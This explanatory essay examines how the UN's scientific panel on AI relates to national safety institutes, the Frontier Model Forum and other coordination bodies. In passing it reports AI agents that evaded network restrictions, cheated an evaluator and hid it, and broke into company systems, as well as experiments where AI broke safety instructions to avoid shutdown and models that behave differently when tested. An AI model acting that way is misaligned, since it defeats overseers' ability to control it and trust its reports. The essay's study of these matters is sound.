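# How an international scientific panel on AI relates to safety institutes, industry forums and other coordination bodies

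## The bodies involved and what each may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a standing group of 40 experts within the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 to tell governments what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

When the Panel was set up, several governments already ran institutes that test advanced AI models. The largest developers had formed an association and made public promises about safety. Another group of scientists was publishing the International AI Safety Report, and diplomats were discussing AI in several forums. A company can look inside its own model, but it has an interest in what the public learns about it. The Panel has no model to test, though it can address every government at once. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how these bodies divide the work and share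 evidence.

### Assessment and evaluation

An evaluation tests a particular AI model or system and produces new evidence. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The best models answered 36% of them correctly in 2023 and around 95% by the first half of 2026.

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, how sure it is and where experts disagree. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel compared those GPQA scores with results from other benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and asked how far such numbers can be trusted. Models sometimes memorise published answers during training, and many tests have become too easy to tell a strong model from a stronger one. Some models may also be able to recognise a test and perform differently because of it. The Panel concluded that capabilities are advancing faster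 than the ability to measure or govern them. It based this conclusion on results published by others and did not test any models itself.

An evaluator needs computing power, access to the model and engineers who can get the most out of it. Its findings about one model may be correct but of no use to a minister who wants to know about schools or jobs. An assessor needs broad knowledge and a reputation for fairness. It can weigh only what others have made available, so it may read everything in print and still miss a result that a company did not disclose.

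The distinction is not always clear. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It was reconstructing events rather than running a test, but what matters for the division of labour is that it produced new evidence others could cite.

### The Panel's mandate and members

The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary UN group that sat from 2023 to 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a universal forum for dialogue, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Member states built on the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the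 Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum where the Panel presents its annual report. States reached consensus without a vote after months of negotiation, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*.

The Panel's central duty, according to the resolution quoted in Arab News's *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analyzing existing research". Its focus on existing research makes it an assessment body. It must produce one report a year. It may also issue thematic briefs (short papers on a single issue) when it thinks them necessary, update the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Panel does not describe having any power to test a model or make a company hand over data. It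 cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and its remit covers only the non-military domain.

UN documents call the Panel's output "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, members may describe what a policy has achieved elsewhere but may not tell governments to adopt it. The Panel's first brief, for example, reviews safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any of them.

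The restriction applies to the Panel's publications, but members speaking in their own name can go further. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio called for a shared mechanism for reporting AI incidents and for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Xinhua identified him by his Panel title, so readers could easily mistake such proposals for findings of the Panel.

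An open call for panel members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two members of any nationality. The United States and China have two each.

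At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who co-founded the news site Rappler, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

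All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, which means they present their own views rather than their employers', but they can keep their jobs. The Panel's *Panel Members* page lists their backgrounds as academia, the private sector, civil society, government or international organisations, and the technical community. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The main safeguard is that members must declare financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Declaring an interest does not remove it, so the phrase "independent experts" in UN press releases needs to be read with some care. The members' independence from the UN itself is stronger, because the secretariat supports them without directing their scientific work and no UN office reviews or approves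 their findings.

### What the Panel has published

The Panel (2026) released its first publication, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, days before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva. The release came just under four months after the Panel's first meeting, which helps to explain the word "preliminary" in the title. The Panel also announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, which is to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May.

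The preliminary report covers seven domains, from the state of the science to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes benefits: more than 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. The report finds that very few actors develop the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, while private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The harms already under way include AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfake-enabled sexual violence and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report also finds that reliable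 methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and it cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. What the report calls the evidence dilemma underlies all these problems: policymakers need evidence before they decide, but research lags behind the technology, and the time to decide may have passed before the results arrive.

The report represents a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point in it. It does not express the views of the United Nations or of any government. A finding in it carries the considerable weight of agreement among most of 40 specialists from very different places, but it is not a commitment by states.

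The Panel published its first thematic brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, and its website lists no other so far. The brief concerns AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. For the brief, the members relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so all their information about the incident was second-hand.

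The Panel's brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. It concludes that stopping this one incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, and it declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is less restrained and says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Yet several members warned against apocalyptic language at an event in New York on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. At that event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which he said experts still disagree about.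 The brief is an advance unedited version, and the Panel plans to post updates.

Secretary-General António Guterres supported the brief and encouraged outside experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He had reason to ask, because these experts hold the evidence that the Panel cannot produce.

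### The bodies beside it

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, and the United States' is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff can run their own evaluations, but the information they get depends heavily on the companies. The Panel found that, although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It described the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic".

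The international network of safety institutes (the Network) has linked some of these national bodies since 2024 so that their staff can compare testing methods and run joint exercises. It has no authority over its members and gets access to models through them.

The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry forum, where AI companies share safety information and agree on practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Its members know more about frontier models than anyone else, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

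A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. It is not an organisation, but it is included here because much of the existing control over frontier models takes this form. For example, some leading developers now restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The Panel points out that the developers set those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification.

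The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a separate series of scientific assessments that began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it too. Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD advise him, but their role is limited to technical feedback, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Like the Panel, the Report endorses no particular policy. This similarity weakens the claim in the Panel's FAQ that the Panel fills a gap "no existing body currently addresses". The FAQ contrasts the Panel with one-off reports and time-limited initiatives, but the Report is a series with regular updates. The Panel has a stronger case for being different because the General Assembly appointed it and it covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

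The Global Dialogue is where states discuss the Panel's findings. All UN member states can take part, alongside people from universities, industry, civil society and the technical community. Its first substantive meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It has no regulatory or enforcement powers, so even a government that accepts every finding of the Panel takes on no new obligation.

National legislatures and regulators hold most of the power to compel. The Security Council can also bind states, and on 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, but any attempt to set rules there would meet resistance. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed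 to drift toward global governance".

The table compares the bodies and gives voluntary commitments a separate row. "Produces" refers to new evidence from tests or investigations, and "synthesises" refers to judgements about existing evidence.

| Body | Who controls it | Produces or synthesises evidence | Access to models | Can it bind anyone? | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Its 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints | Synthesises | No right of access in its mandate | No | Once a year, plus thematic briefs and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly |
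| Safety institutes | National governments | Mainly produce | Largely what developers agree to share | Usually not; regulators hold that power | No common schedule |
| The Network | The member institutes and their governments | Produces some, through joint tests | Through its members | No | No fixed schedule |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Pools what members know and publishes guidance | Members have full access to their own models | No legal power over members | No fixed schedule |
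| Voluntary commitments | Each company that makes them | Produce evidence when a company publishes its tests | The company's own models | Only as a public promise, unless a law or contract adds force | As each company promises or chooses |
| The Report | Its chair, with advice from a panel of country and organisation representatives | Synthesises | None of its own | No | A main report about once a year, with updates in between |
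| Global Dialogue | UN member states | Neither; participants discuss the Panel's findings | None | No | Sessions in July 2026 and May 2027 |

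## How the Panel and government safety institutes divide the work

The usual argument for giving the Panel and the safety institutes different jobs has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The General Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise existing research.
2. The Panel has no laboratory and no right to examine a company's model.
3. Some governments run institutes with the staff, tools and access to test such models.
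4. So the institutes should produce the evidence and the Panel should weigh it.

The premises are broadly true, though each needs some qualification. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that the institutes publish their findings and that the Panel uses them.

### Synthesis without a laboratory

The preliminary report is the product of reading and debate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prepared it through one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and it cites 386 references. The secretariat staff credited at the end of the report handle coordination, fundraising, communications and drafting, with help from rapporteurs at UN agencies, and none of the people listed has the job of testing models.

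The Panel can still reach new conclusions by synthesising evidence that others have made public, as it did in its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its members considered it more serious that current training methods can possibly lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did.

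The Panel has also collected a little information itself. Its members listed the instruments that companies, states and international bodies use to govern AI, and counted more than 40 types. That sort of work doesn't require access to a model. The first premise describes the Panel's job as the General Assembly has defined it so far, but the Assembly could widen it, and the Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks if member states set them.

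The second premise conflates a lack of resources with a lack of permission. Some developers release open-weight models, so anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run it on their own machines. To test one of these, the Panel would need engineers and computing power, but not permission. To test a proprietary model, it would also need permission, and it has none of the three. Sending questions to a proprietary model is sometimes not enough to test it. For example, researchers have built classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it is being honest. The Panel points out that outsiders can check such a classifier on a proprietary model only if the developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

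Individual Panel members do have research groups. Anna Korhonen co-wrote a study of AI and the world's languages that the report cites several times, and Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote the article the report draws on to explain why language models produce fluent but false statements. So the same person may produce evidence at a university and assess it at the UN. But the argument about dividing the work concerns the Panel as a body, which runs no tests.

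### What the institutes do and how they get access

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and by November it had turned this into the first AI safety institute. The United States announced its own that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together as technical government bodies with a clear brief for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

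The institutes' work centres on evaluations, especially tests of whether a model might help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack. If staff can run these before release, a bad result may still change what the company ships. The institutes also do research, much of it on how to test models properly, and contribute to standards. Araujo and colleagues list cooperation as another function, in which they include helping scientists reach a consensus. That is close to the Panel's own job, so the division of work is a little unclear from the institutes' side too.

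How an institute gets access to a model depends on its legal position. An institute without regulatory powers has to ask, and the company decides what to show and when. An institute that can run its own tests on a model produces new evidence, but most government experts only receive the company's test results, so they are reading someone else's work, much as the Panel does. The Panel found that the companies being evaluated also largely design the evaluation methods. Medicines and aircraft have to pass independent checks, whereas the Panel considers that assurance of AI safety rests largely on "developer goodwill".

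An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to preserve it. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes' relationship with industry as productively close, and they report the criticism that this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality. If a company can end a voluntary arrangement, even institute staff acting in good faith will know that when they decide how bluntly to report a disappointing result.

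The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it regulates the AI market across the Union, as well as testing general-purpose models and having an AI safety unit. It can therefore legally enforce its requests, unlike its British and Japanese counterparts.

The table compares five of these bodies. The 2024 column comes from Araujo and colleagues, and the last column gives later developments.

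| Body | Tasks and resources in 2024 | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Evaluations, research and international coordination; £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers | Coordinates the Network and publishes tools for other evaluators |
| United States | Evaluations and standards; $10 million for 2024/25 and about a dozen staff | Remains in the Network; the consortium formed around the institute now concentrates on innovation and adoption |
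| European Union | Regulation, codes of practice and evaluations; €46.5 million to set up | Takes part in the Network alongside France, which has its own institute |
| Japan | Evaluations and work on standards, under the government's science and technology council; funding unclear | Remains in the Network |
| Singapore | Research, at an existing centre that the government gave a new role; $37 million to set up in 2022 | Has published advice on testing whole AI systems |

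The 2024 budgets that Araujo and colleagues compared are enough to show that Britain's institute was better equipped with staff, tools and access than any other. Budgets may have changed a lot since then.

The US government's priorities have changed. NIST, the American standards agency, has renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with the institute. It is now called the NIST AI Consortium and focuses on innovation and adoption. The consortium still works on testing, with six task groups on the measurement and evaluation of AI. But a body that wants firms to adopt AI may choose to measure different things from one that worries about misuse, and the Panel can only synthesise what others have chosen to measure.

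### The Network and the problem of comparing tests

If each institute tests in its own way, the Panel receives results it cannot compare. The Network exists largely to deal with this problem. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India, Russia and the countries of Latin America are not members.

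Members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety" but describes the work better, because the members mostly work together on comparing measurement methods.

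The institutes' joint tests serve the same purpose. Several institutes run the same kind of test to see which differences in results come from the method rather than the model. These differences can be very large. Suppose an AI agent has a 30% chance of completing a task on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%, while one that allows five and counts any success will report about 83%. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think they described different models. Institutes therefore learn more from joint tests about testing than about how dangerous a given model is.

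In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, written mainly for evaluators outside government and the companies. The UK institute (AISI) summarised it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members advise evaluators to define what they want to find out first, then pick benchmarks that suit it. Evaluators should keep their model settings and scoring criteria comparable with other people's. They should also keep proper logs and work repeatedly at elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of a model, because too little effort can make a capable model look harmless.

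The Panel needs a shared method of evaluation so that its members can say whether a result from Singapore and one from London agree or really conflict. One of the complaints in its preliminary report is that countries have no comparable standards for evaluation.

The guidance leaves a gap on testing deployed systems, which both the Panel and the institutes recognise. The Panel holds that evaluators should test the deployed system with its tools, surroundings and users, because the model is only one part of what people will use. AISI reports that Singapore's institute has published advice on this, and that the Network will next work on best practice for AI agents.

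The Panel lists the Network with AI summits, standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". "Partial" is fair, since the Network has only ten members. "Ad hoc" seems harsh for a group with a coordinator, a guidance document and a plan for another, although it does tend to meet alongside other conferences. The Panel also has an interest in the comparison, since it goes on to mention a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option" for a more continuous dialogue.

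### From a British cyber test to the Panel's report

Evidence from the UK institute's work on cyber attacks can be traced from the test to the UN. The tests measure how far an AI agent gets through an attack that has several steps. The number of steps matters because each one adds another chance to fail. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others, it will complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. A quiz on computer security or a test of one isolated skill would not reveal this, so the evaluator has to build an environment in which the agent acts and record how far it gets.

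Folkerts, Payne and colleagues published this work in 2026 as *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*. The Panel cites the paper once, in a passage on how to repair the measurement of AI, beside a test of how well models do economically valuable work. The Panel uses the two papers to show that evaluators are moving from fixed sets of questions to environments where a system has to carry out tasks. It adds that such environments cost more to build than sets of questions and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

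In the UN report, the Panel used a study of what AI agents can do in a cyber attack as an example of good test design, but did not draw on it for any finding about cyber capabilities.

The report bases its findings about cyber capabilities on other evidence. Its case study concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release. For the main facts, it cites Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used the model to look for security flaws. According to the Panel, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 such flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Panel also cites CyberGym, an academic benchmark of 1,507 tasks, on which the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

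The Firefox figure is hard to interpret because the number of fixes goes up both when models improve and when engineers spend more time looking. (The Panel calls the increase a "1,000% surge", although its own numbers imply at least 1,300%.) A fixed set of scenarios, run on one model after another by an organisation that sells none of them, would give a cleaner comparison. The argument for a division of labour assumes that institutes will supply this kind of evidence and the Panel will use it.

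This may simply be because the members had about three months and the announcements about Mythos in April 2026 were hard to ignore. A single citation in a preliminary report also cannot show how the Panel will treat institutes in general. But it does show that publishing a result is not enough to make the Panel weigh it. The paper was public, so the Panel could use it without negotiating with anyone, but cited it for a point about method rather than for its result.

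### What national institutes choose to test and publish

A critic might object that safety institutes serve their own governments, and that a global assessment should not depend on what ten of those governments want to find out.

The institutes' own advice lends this some support. France's institute has published a paper on what evaluators should do when time, computing power, access and expertise run short. As AISI summarises it, they should begin by asking which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. This is a sensible way to spend public money, but it means that national officials' questions determine which tests exist. A health minister in a country without an institute had no part in choosing those tests, and the Panel has no laboratory of its own to run the missing ones.

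Institutes also withhold some details of their tests. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as they can about a test's purpose and method, but should practise "selective disclosure" with the rest, withholding, for example, sets of questions about chemical, biological or cyber attacks and details of how they got round a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help an attacker and could also spoil the test for models trained later.

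These are good reasons, but confidentiality makes the Panel's work harder. Its preliminary report lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemical and biological technology. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to keep their data private in this field, among others. The gap also has other causes, and evaluators can publish results without publishing the questions. Still, Panel members will sometimes have no way to check whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or an easy test.

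The Panel can adjust its confidence in an institute's result rather than accept or reject it whole. If an institute describes its method but withholds its data, the Panel can report the finding with less confidence than it would give to a test that others have repeated. If several institutes backed by different governments reach the same result, the Panel can raise its confidence. The joint tests and the guidance on logs and scoring make these judgments easier, and agreed rules on sharing confidential results would too.

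For this to work, readers have to know how the Panel weighs evidence. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain has a stake in those procedures because it runs one of the main suppliers of evidence, but the suggestion is still a good one. A published rule on how to weigh a government's test against a company's own would have made the cyber case study easier to judge.

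### Countries without an institute

Most countries lack the expertise to contribute to this work. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are not part of the major discussions on governing AI. *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, as saying that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks "remains deeply uneven".

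The evidence in the Panel's report suggests that a good test in London is not enough for everyone, even though a model is the same file wherever it runs. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, and the Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that works through mobile payments in local languages. A tester in London would probably not think of these problems, and would need Tigrinya speakers to check for them.

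Gill also told Goldberg that the risks arise wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context, not only in a few laboratories in the United States and China. The early institutes concentrated on the most advanced models, so even if they tested those perfectly, they would leave many of these risks untested.

Countries without an institute gain the most from the Panel, and this may be the strongest reason to have one. A government with its own testers can read the British or Japanese results and form a view, while a government without any can get a free reading of the evidence from Panel members who are independent of the country that ran the test. This helps those governments understand evidence about other countries' languages and problems, but it does not produce the missing tests for their own.

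The Panel suggests that national and regional institutes, and lending technical staff to regulators, may help to build capacity. A regional body seems more realistic for small states, given what the existing institutes cost. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General Guterres called for comparable assessments and for help so that countries can test AI in their own conditions, as reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He said that a UN-supported network for building AI capacity now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and that he had proposed a global fund. Training people does not in itself give a country a centre that can test models, but it is probably a necessary first step.

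Until then, the third premise holds for a handful of places. The Panel called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic", and its own work depends on the evidence they supply.

### The position of the United States

According to the Panel's report, American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The US government is therefore probably the best placed to learn what the leading developers know, but it opposes the Panel.

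At first, the United States let the resolution founding the Panel pass without a vote. It was willing to vote alone that morning, since it cast the only vote against a different text, on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and opposed the appointments. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Newsday reported. She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies.

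The Panel cannot regulate anything, so this description of it is wrong. The more serious version of the worry is that a UN assessment could help bring about rules that the United States would not want. The mandate does not rule that out, but the objection is to what other governments might do with the findings, and it would apply equally to a good scientific report from anyone else.

The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the Russian expert, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The United States was the only member of the Network to vote against or abstain. The count does not include 72 of the Assembly's 193 members, so it is not evidence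 of their views. But it does show that the United States was isolated, even among the countries with which it compares testing methods.

Whether it has kept the same distance from the International AI Safety Report is harder to establish. Governments nominate representatives to that report's advisory panel, so a government can stay out by nominating no one. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice lists the nominees as of July 2025, when Australia, for instance, had yet to name one. The notice therefore doesn't show who advised on the 2026 edition.

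The United States, meanwhile, has stayed in the Network, and AISI still counted it among the ten members in 2026. American officials evidently object much more to a UN body that assesses AI than to working with other governments on how to measure it.

This limits the damage to the Panel, which can synthesize published results whether or not the researchers' governments approve of it. The Panel can cite any paper that an American institute or company publishes, and it cites many. Its two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, have kept their seats. The vote also does not prevent an American company from giving a foreign institute access to its model.

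The Panel loses what it could get only through cooperation, such as early access to results, explanations of puzzling ones, and tests run at its request. It then depends more heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

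## What industry forums can supply, and the conflicts of interest

The Panel depends on what AI companies choose to reveal, and some of them already share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum). The Forum's members know about unreleased models, failed tests and attempts to misuse their products. This information would be useful to the Panel, but the members stand to gain or lose from the Panel's conclusions.

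### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Forum is a non-profit of the American legal type used by trade associations, not charities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum does not lobby, though its members do so on their own behalf. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies also promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance does not mention one.

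*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a US House committee in June, lists the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American. For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. No Chinese developer belongs, even though that definition is fairly generous. Even if the members told the Panel everything they knew, there would still be a large gap in its information.

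The Forum's scope is also much narrower than the Panel's. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety and security, above all from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore has little to offer a Panel member writing about schools, wages or minority languages.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports and shorter briefs on the subjects it works on. One report covers frontier capability assessments, the Forum's term for the procedures a developer uses to find out whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon. Such a report explains how companies test, so an outsider can compare the method with what the safety institutes recommend. If the results for a particular model are published at all, they come from the company that built it. The Forum has also put more than $10 million into research and evaluations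 on AI security, according to Meserole.

### What the members share and what they publish

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They tell one another about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They share information on threats, meaning attempts to break into or tamper with a model, and on who may be behind them. They also report "capabilities of concern", signs that a model could help cause large-scale harm.

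There is a good argument for companies to share safety warnings with each other in private. Suppose a company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The same prompt may work on a rival's model. A quick, confidential warning to the rival protects people better than a public one, which would also reach anyone who wanted to use the prompt.

The drawback is that outsiders learn very little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures or examples, so a reader cannot tell whether the members exchanged a few warnings or thousands, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum has used some of the material to build test sets and to write guidance on requests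 that could serve either research or an attack. It planned to publish more about these later in the year, and to share other tools privately with people outside the membership because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

Antitrust law is another reason for secrecy, because competitors who exchange information about their products can break it. The Forum designed its system to keep them within the law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share, but they may not get much more freedom to do so. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The chairman worried that the leading companies would use such coordination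 to keep out competitors.

The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, has a broader membership than the Forum. It includes universities, charities, campaign groups and media organisations, so people who have no product to sell can question those who do. A company is unlikely to describe a new security flaw in front of that audience. The Partnership is therefore better than the Forum for finding out who objects to a practice, but worse for finding out what went wrong inside a model. Membership also doesn't give civil society groups much power. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it didn't think the Partnership had changed how the companies behaved.

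### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all members of the Forum, plan to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which broke the story. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) relayed the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and noted that her outlet had not verified it, but OpenAI had already confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

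The companies have modeled the new authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce any of this. FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, Stan writes, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

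The authority would matter to the Panel mainly because of the auditors. Scientists would normally trust an outside firm's audit more than a company's own test because it looks independent, but some of that extra trust is misplaced if the companies decide who may be an auditor. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group has also considered the head of METR as a possible scientific adviser, although it had not yet contacted some of the people on its list. METR investigated the OpenAI incident on which the Panel based its first brief. If the head of METR became an adviser, the Panel would have to mention that role whenever it cited METR, even though the role would not make METR's work wrong.

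### What the Panel could ask the Forum for

The Panel and the Forum seem to have no formal link. The Panel's FAQ does not list any industry forum among the outside experts the Panel may consult. The Forum says it wants to share information with governments, universities, civil society and industry, but does not mention the Panel. Neither body's rules appear to prevent the Panel from asking the Forum for help.

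The Panel can most easily use the Forum's published methods, because it needs no permission to do so. It could compare the Forum's account of how to test for dangerous capabilities with the guidance from the Network of safety institutes and tell governments where the two differ. The Forum's members can also judge whether a test is practical, which is hard to know without having run it.

Aggregated data would be more useful, and publishing it would not help attackers much. In September 2026 Axios reported, according to Fladgate, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. If there were 30,000 incidents, something went wrong in 0.3% of tasks if the agents carried out 10 million, but in 30% if they carried out 100,000.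 The companies presumably know the number of tasks, and the Forum could publish combined figures for its members so that no firm had to reveal its own. It could also publish how many jailbreaks worked on more than one company's model and how long the members took to fix them.

Receiving the same facts in confidence would be less useful to the Panel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes how a developer may voluntarily brief a government agency on a new capability or on early results from its own attempts to break a model. A regulator can act on a private briefing, but the Panel has to write a report that others can check. If it cannot name the source of a finding, readers have to take both the company and the Panel on trust.

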